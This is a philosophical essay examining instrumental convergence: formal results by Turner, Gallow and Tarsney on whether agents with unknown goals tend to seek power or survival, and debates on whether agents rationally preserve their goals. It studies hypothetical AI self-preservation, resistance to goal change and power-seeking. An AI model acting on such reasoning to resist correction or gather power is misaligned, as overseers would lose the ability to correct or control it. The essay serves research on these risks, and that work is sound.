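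A natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see hardly any difference between states in Dreamland, and so would value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but anyone who makes it can no longer rely on counting states. The same problem arises with the islands. Suppose island A has three beaches, and we count arriving at each beach as a separate outcome. There are now five outcomes, three of them on A, so the first ferry leads to the best one with a probability of 3/5 instead of 1/3, even though nothing about the ferries or the islands has changed. Whether three beaches should count as three outcomes depends on whether the agent is likely to care which beach it is on.

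Thorstad also objects to the use of reassigned rewards, because an agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and nothing else at more than 2 will shut itself down, even though it would go to the right-hand room if we swapped the value of shutdown with the value of a position there. The argument may assume that the agent could easily have had the swapped values. Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He could not easily have had these values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to his options would greatly increase the number of reassignments that favour a crime, but it would not make him more likely to harm her.

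This seems right about any agent whose upbringing or training we know something about. The theorems were meant for an observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals, and the number of reassignments gives such an observer at least some guidance. But Turner and colleagues say their results also hold when we know exactly which reward function an agent will optimise. The theorems are still true in that case, but they don't help us predict what the agent will do.

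The 2021 theorems are also limited to optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later acknowledged that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal at earning reward. They extended the results to "retargetable" ways of making decisions, which are roughly those that can be directed towards different outcomes by changing their settings. For example, choosing at random from the best few options may be retargetable, though it isn't optimal. This makes the theorems relevant to more agents, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's objection, because the results are still based on counting possible settings, not on which ones training is likely to produce.

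### Gallow's random desires

Gallow starts from a different picture of ignorance. He describes an agent's desires by a function D that assigns a number to each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy the agent better. We don't know which function the agent has. He assumes that:

- We expect every world to satisfy the agent to the same degree, μ.
- A world is as likely to be better than μ by any given amount as to be worse than μ by that amount.
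- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow also describes worlds in enough detail that we can tell from each one which act the agent chose. He calls these "grand world" decisions. In a "small world" decision, two acts might lead to the same world. Suppose an agent can choose any one of several prizes or have someone pick one at random. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it can't prefer the random pick to every prize. But an agent that enjoys surprises might, and only the grand-world description allows for this. Gallow thinks this description is the right one for real decisions. If we want to know whether an agent would interrupt its calculation of pi to seize our resources, we shouldn't assume that it has no objection to the interruption.

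Gallow's first important result is that for any two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. Any desires that favour the first act can be reversed by making every world that was better than μ worse than μ by the same amount, and vice versa. The new desires favour the second act. His assumptions make the two sets of desires equally likely, so the two preferences are equally likely too. If the agent's only options are to rob a bank or to water the garden, we should consider it equally likely to choose either.

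With three or more acts, the odds need not be even, because some acts leave more to chance than others. The worth of an act with several possible results is an average of what they are worth to the agent, and good and bad results partly cancel out. An act with one certain result is therefore more likely to be either very good or very bad by the agent's lights. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by

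‖P_A‖ = √(Σ_W P_A(W)²)

where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for one with two equally likely results, and 0.5 for one with four. If the values of all the worlds come from the same bell curve, the agent is more likely to choose an act the higher this number is. In Gallow's illustration, it chooses three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. A choice between the three acts just described gives the same figures.

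The bias is small, and it doesn't clearly favour anything on Bostrom's list. As Gallow points out, an agent that improves its own mind can't be sure what it will choose afterwards, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance than the alternatives. Eliminating humanity might make the future more predictable, but trying to could also have very unpredictable results, because people would respond. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to say 500,000,000.

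Gallow also proves that an agent choosing between n acts in a grand-world decision has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of choosing any given one. The agent has a probability of 1/2 of preferring that act to any one alternative. Learning that it prefers the act to one alternative can't make it less likely to prefer the act to another, since the first preference is some evidence that the act is a good one. So the probability that it prefers the act to all n − 1 alternatives is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This bound is 25 per cent for three acts, 12.5 per cent for four and less than 0.1 per cent for eleven, so it rules out very little when many acts are available.

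### More choices without more safety

Gallow finds a bias like the one in the islands case when the agent makes a series of choices instead of just one. Suppose somebody offers an agent a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and the agent cares only about which one it gets, the first has only a 1/10 chance of being the best, so the agent will probably wait.

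Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should approach such a series. A "resolute" agent picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and takes that into account now. Gallow shows that both are biased towards waiting. Only one of the resolute agent's plans involves taking the first prize, while the sophisticated agent compares the first prize with the best of all the others. (The same reasoning suggests that in many decisions an agent is likely to keep its present desires.)

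A bias towards further choices can lead an agent to risk death, even though dying would leave it with no choices. In Gallow's example, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds, there are eleven possible plans: take the safe option immediately, take it after surviving one round, and so on, up to playing all ten. If a resolute agent is equally likely to prefer any of these plans, it will play at least one round with a probability of 10/11. An agent that plans to play all ten has only about a 16 per cent chance of surviving.

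A sophisticated agent is less likely to play, though Gallow says it is still biased towards playing. Most people would refuse because they want to live, which can't be assumed of an agent whose goals are unknown. The agent might want to live only as a means to its other goals, but whether that makes the safe option best depends on what those goals are and what it could do after the game.

Gallow argues, without claiming that agents would be reckless, that we can't predict whether they will protect themselves until we know which decisions they face. We would also need to know this to predict whether they would get rid of people. Getting rid of people might protect an agent's later choices from interference, but it might also leave the agent with fewer choices, since many of our decisions come from dealing with others.

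### Tarsney's ranges of outcomes

Tarsney thinks the idea that agents tend to seek power is partly right, and he tries to state it without Turner's assumptions about rewards and discounting or Gallow's assumptions about the symmetry of desires. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes (at least three). The agent gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility.

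Each position in the tree gives the agent a range of lotteries to choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over the outcomes. For Tarsney, having power means having a wide range of lotteries. For example, someone who can reach whichever of three islands she chooses with probability 0.8 has more power than someone who can do so with probability 0.5.

He treats an agent's utilities as random, subject to three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability of an assignment of utilities. No region of possible assignments has a probability of zero. The probability that the agent likes every outcome equally is zero or negligible, since such an agent would have no goals. He doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

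Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose a higher-ranked position as a lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, the ranking must meet the definition for every way of generating utilities that satisfies his conditions. He examines four senses in which one position might give an agent more power than another.

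| Sense of "more power" | What it requires | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | Strict |
| Interiority | X's range surrounds Y's, extending further in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | As inclusion, but after swapping the labels of some outcomes in Y | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | As interiority, but after such a swap | Strict |

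Inclusion makes X at least as good as Y for every agent, because an agent can do in X whatever it could have done in Y. Some agents want one of the extra lotteries, so X is better for them. The two islanders are an example of interiority. The position with 0.8 gives an agent a better lottery than the position with 0.5, whichever island it likes best, unless it likes every island equally.

Permuted inclusion is closest to the idea behind Turner's theorems, but it does not always make an agent more likely to choose X. Tarsney's counterexample has three outcomes. Position Y offers one lottery over them, while X offers two, which the agent can also mix.

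| Lottery | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| X, option 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| X, option 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels of the first two outcomes, Y's lottery becomes the first of X's options, so X counts as more powerful. But an agent is equally likely to prefer either of these outcomes to the other, and it will choose Y if it prefers the first and X if it prefers the second. X's extra option is useful only to agents that would have chosen X without it.

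Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney replies that his results also show something about what agents would give up for power. Suppose an agent values one island at 1 and the other two at 0, and is offered a gamble on the 0.8 position in exchange for the 0.5 position. If it loses, it goes to an island it values at 0. It would accept the gamble if the risk of losing was below 37.5 per cent, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the remaining probability in each position is shared equally between the other two islands, an agent that valued its second-best island at 0.9 would accept a risk of only about 18.5 per cent. We can therefore predict that both agents would take some risk, but we can't predict how much without knowing how they value the islands.

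Tarsney also thinks these notions of power cover several of Bostrom's examples. An agent that no longer exists has only one option, which is to do nothing. If it could get the same result by surviving and doing nothing, surviving gives it at least as wide a range of lotteries. Free information can't narrow an agent's range either, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money might improve its chances whatever its goals, though Tarsney admits this requires a good deal of idealisation. In practice, most choices close off some possibilities while keeping others open, so the two stricter senses of power, inclusion and interiority, will rarely apply exactly.

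### Power that cannot be ranked

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every position in a way that predicts which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control. With four outcomes, an agent in position X can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. In position Y, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the other three with 1/6.

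An easily pleased agent might give one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1, while one that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0.

| Agent | Expected utility of X | Expected utility of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent chooses X because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the second chooses Y because it wants the one good outcome. An agent picked at random will almost certainly choose X if nearly all agents are easy to please, like the first, and Y if nearly all are hard to please, like the second. Tarsney's three conditions allow both possibilities, so a measure that ranked either position above the other would give the wrong prediction in one of the two cases.

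Turner's formula assigns a number to every state, but only once we supply a distribution of goals. If we draw the four utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and average the value of the best available lottery, X and Y both come out at exactly 0.6. This tie reflects the distribution we chose, and we can't infer from it what easily pleased agents will do.

The problem becomes less serious when an agent could have almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small differences to expected utility. Such agents would seek nearly absolute power unless they already had very good prospects or would have to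 give up too much in the attempt.

This exception matters because fears about superintelligence are often about just such an agent. But in a world like ours, Tarsney notes, many agents limit each other's power. Even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power, and trying to gain more power often means taking great risks and giving up other things they might want, such as a quiet private life. In that world, his results may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. They also don't imply that an agent will try to make others less powerful. In his example, a group of friends are so deferential that any of them could choose everyone's pizza toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. Agents with conflicting goals are less likely to be able to gain power without taking it from each other.

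### Which goals, and which outcomes

Gallow and Tarsney differ partly because they assume different distributions of goals. Suppose an agent can go either to island A or to one of three other islands, chosen at random. Gallow's assumptions make the agent equally likely to prefer either option. But if it thinks that only one of the four islands is good, it has a 1/4 chance of preferring A. If it thinks that all but one are good, it has a 3/4 chance. Both cases satisfy Tarsney's symmetry condition, and populations very close to them satisfy all three of his conditions. Gallow's assumptions exclude both cases, because he assumes that a world is as likely to be much better than average as much worse. This is a further assumption about the agent's goals, though someone who knows nothing about those goals may find it natural.

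They also describe outcomes differently. Suppose an agent can go to island A now, or wait and then choose between A, B and C. If it cares only about where it ends up, waiting is never worse than going now, and is better whenever A isn't its favourite. If it tosses a coin to break ties, it waits with probability 5/6. On a grand-world description, however, reaching A now and reaching A after waiting are different outcomes. If the agent's desires for the four outcomes are independent, going now is best with probability 1/4.

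The same difference affects what they say about survival. Tarsney's argument relies on an agent being able to survive, do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died. In a grand-world description, these can't be the same outcome, because the worlds include what the agent chose, and the agent might care about the difference. Tarsney's simple argument leaves this possibility out, so it assumes that the agent has no desires about its own survival. Tarsney accepts that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself. But he suggests that if we know nothing about its goals, we should think it just as likely to be attracted to power, so there might still be some bias towards power overall.

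Both descriptions make assumptions about what agents care about. It is odd to treat wanting to reach A now and wanting to reach A an hour later as independent desires, since most agents that want to be on an island would probably want both. It is also odd to assume that no agent cares how an outcome comes about, since people often do. We have to decide which differences an agent might care about before we can count its possible goals, and the Dreamland and beach examples show how much can depend on that decision.

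Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be random, or close to random. His argument leaves open the possibility that their goals will predictably make them uninterested in power. People who choose how a system is trained already know something about its likely goals, and an observer who treats those goals as random ignores that evidence.

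## Whether a goal gives a reason to keep that goal

The calculations about random goals mostly assumed that an agent's goals stay the same from its first choice to its last. If Sia may want to count shells tomorrow, an observer can't infer from her present interest in sand that she will spend next year earning money for lamps. Bostrom expects capable agents to prevent such changes because their present goals give them an instrumental reason to do so. Since he is making a prediction, this is an explanatory reason. Some critics reply that an agent can abandon any goal without being instrumentally irrational, which is a claim about what rationality requires.

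### Bostrom's argument and its exceptions

Suppose Ana's ferry leaves tomorrow instead of tonight, with the same chances and prices as before. This evening somebody offers her a pill that, while she sleeps, will take away her wish to be on the island. If she refuses it, she will buy a ticket in the morning, which has an expected utility of 8. If she takes it, she will stay at home, which is worth 0. Both figures measure what she wants this evening, so refusing is worth 8 to her. Bostrom reasons in the same way about agents in general.

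Other considerations can outweigh this reason. If the pill came with a dinner this evening that Ana valued at 9, she would do better to take it.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version of the argument, on which an agent that cares only about maximising its utility function would never choose an act that it expected to alter that function. Bostrom doesn't go so far. He lists four considerations that may lead an agent to change its own final goals on purpose:

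- If others can see what an agent's goals are, it may gain by changing them. Nobody will sell Sia lamps on credit if she cares only about sand, because she would have no motive to pay. She might therefore adopt a second final goal, keeping her promises, and let the seller verify that she has done so.
- Other people may have preferences about an agent's goals, and the agent may want to satisfy or frustrate those preferences.
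- An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone whom compassion motivates.
- Part of a goal may cost more to store than it is worth. Suppose Sia's goal includes a rule for counting grains under snow. If the chance of snow on her beach is 0.001, and the rule would then be worth 10 to her, she should delete it if storing it costs her more than 0.01.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that exceptions arise especially when other agents' actions depend on what an agent's goals are.

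In all four cases, the agent changes its goals because of goals it already has. If the lamps would help Sia's count enough, her present goal favours taking on the second goal, even if she then has to spend some days working for the lamp seller. The exceptions show that an agent need not always keep its goals, but they fit the idea behind Bostrom's argument that an agent judges a change of goals by the goals it has when it chooses.

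People often seem happy to let their values drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their final goals are and want to be able to revise their beliefs about them. Someone who discovers that she only ever wanted honour because it pleased her parents has corrected a belief about her goals, perhaps without changing any of her final goals.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

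1. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. Before an agent abandons a goal, it can take whatever means the goal requires at that time.
3. After it abandons the goal, the goal is no longer one that it has, so instrumental rationality doesn't require it to take any means to it.
4. So there is no time at which an agent, by abandoning a goal, fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

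In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers her some. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She didn't turn down any cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal.

Southan and his co-authors distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends based on reasons. If Ronya had good reason to keep eating cake, she may have made a mistake about ends. Defenders of the convergence thesis can't appeal to such mistakes, because the thesis is supposed to cover agents that are good at finding means but may have almost any final goal. Ends-rationality also wouldn't guarantee that agents kept their goals, since an agent that chose its ends for good reasons might well give up counting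 sand.

In online discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it and is usually rational. The paper claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't prohibit abandoning the goal. The wide-scope requirement of coherence similarly permits Ana to give up her trip instead of buying a ticket.

### Lapses and pills

The timing argument works well for a goal that simply lapses. Suppose Ana decides on Monday to visit the island on Saturday, but has lost interest by Thursday, when tickets go on sale. She doesn't need to do anything about the trip on Monday, and on Thursday she no longer has a goal that requires a ticket, so she is never incoherent.

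The argument is less convincing when an agent can foresee the change and prevent it. In one critic's adaptation of an example from the paper, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal and never finish the wall unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. The timing argument implies that she is never irrational, because she paints on the first day and no longer has the goal on the second. The critic replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and knows she won't achieve it unless she presses.

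Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it ensures now that it will later lack the means it needs, but they make an exception when what it will lack is the goal itself. Marian's wall will stay unfinished, but by the time this counts as a failure, painting it will no longer be her goal.

The critic answered that Marian is irrational because she doesn't take a means she knows is necessary while she still has the goal. Failing to achieve a goal doesn't make someone irrational about means, since a rational person can fail through bad luck.

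The critic seems to have the stronger argument. Suppose a woman wants her daughter to inherit her house and knows that this will happen only if she signs a will today. She is irrational if she leaves the will unsigned, even though she will be dead and have no goals by the time someone else inherits the house. Southan and colleagues could reply that a will is an ordinary means and not a goal, but they justify their exception by saying that the agent no longer has the goal when the failure occurs, which is also true of the dead woman. The same justification would imply that an agent never neglects a means by letting itself be destroyed, however much it still had to do.

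Ana has to act to lose her goal, by swallowing the pill. Suppose that this evening she intends to reach the island tomorrow, and believes she will get there only if she now intends to refuse the pill. If she instead intends to swallow it, she violates the standard requirement of means-end coherence while she still has that goal.

Coherence permits Ana to give up the trip as an end, but not to keep that end while arranging to lose it. Someone might defend her by saying that taking the pill is just her way of giving up the trip. This defence works only if she gave up the end before taking the pill. She may, for example, have already concluded that the island isn't worth the fare, and be taking the pill to get rid of a lingering wish to go. If she hasn't given up the end, she is neglecting a means to it until the pill takes effect.

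If an agent has no intentions, we can still ask whether taking the pill has lower expected utility than refusing it, but the answer depends on which goals we use to value the outcomes.

### Which goals to judge the future by

Several people who discussed the paper thought that this was the real source of the disagreement. Let Vₜ be the function that represents how an agent values states of the world at time t, let V₀ be the one it has when it makes its choice, and let sₜ be the state of the world at time t. The agent might try to maximise either of two sums:

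Present goals: E[Σₜ V₀(sₜ)]

Goals at the time: E[Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ)]

E is the expected value, and the sums run over all times from the choice onwards. The first sum uses the agent's current goals to value every future state, while the second uses the goals the agent will have when that state occurs.

Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips can choose between two acts today. Both produce 10 paperclips, but the second also changes the machine's goal to making cakes. Tomorrow the machine will make 10 paperclips or 10 cakes, depending on its goal at that time. Each item is worth 1 to an agent whose goal is to make that kind of item.

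| Act today | Made today | Made tomorrow | Value by present goals | Value by goals at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 10 paperclips | 10 paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Change the goal | 10 paperclips | 10 cakes | 10 | 20 |

A machine that maximises the first sum will keep its goal, while one that maximises the second has no preference between the acts, but would change its goal if cakes were any easier to make than paperclips. One commenter observed that an agent of the second kind would immediately want to give itself very easy goals, if it could.

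Others suggested that the timing argument is about agents that consider only the present step. If the machine considers only today's output, the two acts are equally good, since each produces 10 paperclips. Southan replied that the argument does not depend on how far ahead an agent looks.

Southan also denied that the argument relies on the second sum, arguing that an agent that abandons its goal need not become better satisfied but has nothing left to be dissatisfied about. The commenter who pressed this point restated Ronya's goal as minimising the number of times somebody presents her with cake and she doesn't eat it. There will be no such occasions if she keeps the goal, and one, on Tuesday, if she abandons it. Southan answered that the number of failures is still zero, because on Tuesday she fails by her old goal but not by any goal she has then.

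Either count could be right, depending on what Ronya wants. Parfit noted in *Reasons and Persons* that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if she still wants to by then. If Ronya wants cake only in this way, it doesn't matter, even by the standards she holds on Monday, whether she refuses it on Tuesday after losing her taste for it, so she has no reason on Monday to protect her goal.

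Many other goals don't depend on the agent continuing to have them. The woman with the house wants her daughter to inherit it even if she herself later stops wanting this. An agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible, whether or not it keeps wanting them, will count it as a loss if the calculation ends because it has lost interest. The timing argument seems sound for conditional goals, but it doesn't show that every goal is conditional.

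One commenter argued that people are likely to build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it relies on more assumptions than Bostrom and Omohundro might like, since they wanted to predict the behaviour of almost any superintelligence, including one quite unlike present systems.

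### Goals without desires

Another commenter doubted that someone can have a goal without caring whether it is achieved. If an employee tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but he has no desire to finish it, he isn't being honest. Others compared an AI system's attitude to its goals with Gandhi's attitude to murder. Gandhi would presumably refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want anyone killed.

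Southan preferred to define a final goal broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, because a superintelligence may not care about things as people do. Gandhi may have further reasons to refuse the pill, since he believes that murder is wrong and becoming a murderer might make his own life worse. But an artificial agent may have no moral beliefs or well-being, so a general argument for goal preservation can't rely on either. Southan also noted that a system built to be unable to change its goal would keep it, but not for an instrumental reason.

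The objection requires less of an agent than the Gandhi example suggests. On the weak definition, an agent with a goal only has to be disposed to pursue it, whatever the agent feels. If the goal isn't conditional, and the agent represents a pill as likely to prevent the goal from coming about, it is disposed to refuse the pill for the same reason it is disposed to avoid other obstacles. An agent could swallow such pills indifferently while avoiding every other obstacle, but we would probably describe its goal as conditional.

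This disposition is enough to predict the agent's behavior, even if behaving differently would not be irrational. Southan said in the discussion that the timing argument isn't itself a prediction about what agents will do.

### When changing a goal is the best means to it

An agent that judges everything by its present goal may still do best by changing that goal. In an example from Gallow, Sia repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as many times as possible. Pressing the left button changes her goal to pressing the right one as many times as possible, and pressing the right button gives her the goal of pressing the left one.

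Sia wants to press the left button, but she can keep that goal only by always pressing the right one. If she instead presses whichever button she wants at the time in each of ten rounds, she will alternate and press the left button five times. Changing her goal is therefore the best way to achieve her original goal, so a utility maximiser would sometimes choose to alter its utility function.

Some changes to an agent's goal also make no difference to its behavior. One commenter imagined a machine whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. If killing people could never help it make more paperclips, it would behave the same way without the rule against killing, so it has no instrumental reason to keep that rule.

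Gallow's button example shows that some desires favour changing one's desires, but not how often desires do this. When he treats Sia's desires as random, he finds that she is biased towards keeping them. This is the only item on Bostrom's list for which he finds such a bias.

Suppose Sia will later have to choose between two options. If she lets somebody alter her desires now, she is certain to choose the first. If she keeps them, she can choose either. Gallow describes the world in enough detail that choosing the first option with altered desires is a different outcome from choosing it with her present ones, so there are three possible outcomes. Keeping her desires lets her choose whichever she prefers from two of these outcomes.

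If she values the three outcomes independently, and the same probability distribution describes her possible valuations of each, then each is equally likely to be the best. Two of these outcomes involve keeping her desires, so she will prefer to keep them two times in three. If she would have ten options later, and her altered self were still certain to choose a particular one, the figure would be ten in eleven. If she would have only one option later, there would be two outcomes and no bias toward keeping her desires.

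If Sia cared only about which of the two options she ended up with, and broke ties by tossing a coin, she would keep her desires three-quarters of the time.

Having more options after her desires change wouldn't help Sia in the same way. Suppose somebody offers to alter her desires and then let her choose among ten islands. She will choose according to her altered desires. If she can predict which island she will pick, the offer is worth no more to her now than being sent straight there.

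### A requirement, a reason or a tendency

Instrumental rationality doesn't require agents in general to keep their final goals. Sia would be making a mistake by keeping hers if she wants to press the left button, and Ana can coherently decide that she no longer cares about the island. But the timing argument doesn't refute a narrower requirement. If an agent intends an end, and believes it will achieve that end only if it now intends to prevent a change of goal, it must either intend to prevent the change or revise its intention or its belief about the end.

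An agent with an unconditional goal will also usually have a defeasible explanatory reason to keep it, much as Ana has a reason to put her ticket somewhere safe overnight, since losing either the ticket or the wish to go could keep her from reaching the island. Whether she also has a normative reason to refuse the pill depends on the earlier disputes. A Humean will say her desire gives her one. Raz will say she has one only if the island is worth visiting, and in that case she may still have a reason to go after the pill has taken away her wish to.

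An observer who knows what Ana wants and that nobody is offering her anything better can be fairly confident she will refuse the pill. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals has to rely on a statistical tendency like the one Gallow found, and the strength of that tendency depends on which choices the agent will face later.

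## Whether convergence needs a theory of practical reason

The disputes about normative reasons did not affect the prediction that Ana would refuse the pill. Whether they affect the convergence thesis depends on how we read the thesis. It can be read as a normative claim, that agents with very different final goals have normative reasons to seek survival, resources and the other things on Bostrom's list, or as a predictive claim, that such agents are likely to seek them.

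We can't assess the normative reading without a substantive theory of which ends agents have normative reason to pursue or which actions they have normative reason to take. If Humeans are right, the normative reading is probably true of many agents. If reasons pass only from worthwhile ends to means, a worthless goal gives an agent no normative reason to take the means to it. The predictive reading seems to need only an account of how agents choose.

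Bostrom's wording sometimes suggests the normative reading. For example, he expects greater intelligence to help an agent notice its "true instrumental reasons". But he could have said that greater intelligence helps the agent find out what would serve its goals, and his prediction would be just as well supported.

The table applies the five views to Sia's worthless project of counting sand, which she would be much more likely to finish if she had money for lamps and helpers.

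| View | Does she have a normative reason to get the money? | Is she incoherent if she doesn't try? | Can we predict that she will try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals give reasons | Yes, because it serves what she wants | Left open | Only if she tends to act on such reasons |
| Means inherit the reasons for ends | Not from her goal, because the count is worthless | She ignores no reason, but may be functioning badly as an agent | Only if she pursues the count anyway |
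| Instrumental rationality is coherence | Left open | Yes, if she intends to finish and believes she will only if she now intends to get the money | Not from coherence alone, since she could give up the count |
| Means-end reasoning makes an agent | For Korsgaard, only if there is a reason to count | She falls short as an agent | Probably, though not on every occasion |
| Convergence is only a prediction | Left open | Left open | Yes, if she is capable and trying costs her little |

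The prediction in the last row is compatible with all of these views, because it depends on what Sia wants and believes, what she would have to give up to get the money, and how she tends to choose. Schroeder and Raz disagree about her reasons, but they have the same grounds for expecting her to look for work.

We can find out what Sia wants without assuming anything about how she ought to behave, even if the philosopher Donald Davidson was right that we can attribute beliefs and desires to people only by treating them as largely rational. If he was, anyone who infers Sia's goal from her behaviour must assume that she mostly does what she thinks will work. They needn't also assume that she ought to. And because the assumption they do need concerns only how her attitudes and actions fit together, it leaves open whether sand is worth counting.

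If Sia tended to do whatever she really had reason to do, the prediction would depend on a substantive theory of practical reason. An observer would have to know whether the count was pointless before predicting whether she would buy lamps.

### Whether a clever agent would question its goal

Some philosophers think we should expect a superintelligent agent to question a goal like Sia's. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument that AI could end humanity as follows:

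1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. Premise 1 is about general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

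Müller and Cannon argue that we can't repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If intelligence is general, premise 2 is doubtful. A person brought up to care only about counting sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and a superintelligent agent should be at least as capable of doing so.

If intelligence is merely instrumental, premise 1 is doubtful. The program AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that electricity, money and people affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon compare this with the work of a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is, whereas a foot soldier only looks for ways to carry out his orders. If a program can think of robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, they see no reason why it would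 not also consider whether winning is important.

The stopping point seems less arbitrary than they suggest. The program considers electricity because it can't win without it. It can consider human pain for the same reason, perhaps to predict what people will do if it hurts them, and it may understand pain very well. But it has no tendency to play less well to spare people pain, and being good at finding out what affects its chances of winning doesn't give it one.

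Häggström (2021) makes a related reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where he distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent agent could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is too intelligent to believe it. Häggström thinks that a superintelligent agent that cares only about winning at Go would also reject the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility", because its utility is just the number of games it wins.

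This works only if "utility" means the agent's own utility. Müller and Cannon also list the thought that stabbing someone hurts them, which is true whatever the agent wants. There may be moral truths like this too. Häggström accepts that a sufficiently intelligent agent might then give up its goal, but only if three things were true:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
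- Any such agent that knows what it is must act on it.

Philosophers dispute all three, and Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out. He admits that one of his arguments against it is partly circular. He had argued that if a machine gave up making paperclips for something worthier, making paperclips could never have been its final goal, but this assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind.

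If all three claims were true, sufficiently intelligent agents would share a final goal, and to predict what they would do, we would need to know what morality requires. These agents might not be safe. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, for example, they might replace human beings with something that feels more pleasure. Häggström also mentions Stuart Armstrong's suggestion to him that reflection might lead agents to one of a limited number of final goals. We would then need to know which goals those were.

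Müller and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. This reading seems too strong. The thesis is true if a very intelligent agent can reflect on its goal and keep it. Human beings sometimes revise their goals, but this doesn't show that enough intelligence would make anyone do it. Bostrom answers that a system can be very powerful even if it lacks something that full rationality requires. We would have reason to fear a system that could outplan every government, even if a fully rational agent would have given up the system's goal.

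However, Bostrom's answer doesn't tell us how likely such systems are. Müller and Cannon are right that we can't infer much from game-playing programs that consider only the board, and a system that can think as widely as people do might also learn to question its final goals. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage, but they don't count this as a danger from superintelligence.

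Korsgaard's conclusion that instrumental reason can't stand alone doesn't rule out such a system either. If she is right, Sia may be under no requirement to buy lamps, and perhaps she doesn't really will her end. But she can still be disposed to buy them. Korsgaard's argument would matter to the prediction only if nothing could pursue an end for long without approving of it. This may be roughly true of people, as Wallace's book-burner suggests, but a chess program can finish a game without judging that chess is worth playing.

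### Whether expected utility is neutral among goals

To predict what an agent will do, we need to know how it chooses as well as what it wants. Omohundro and Tarsney assume that it maximises expected utility. This seems neutral, because the same formula applies whether the agent wants to visit an island, count sand or commit murder. But in *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Jean Hampton argued that expected utility theory constrains people's ends as well as their choice of means, and that instrumental reasoning already relies on norms that desires can't explain.

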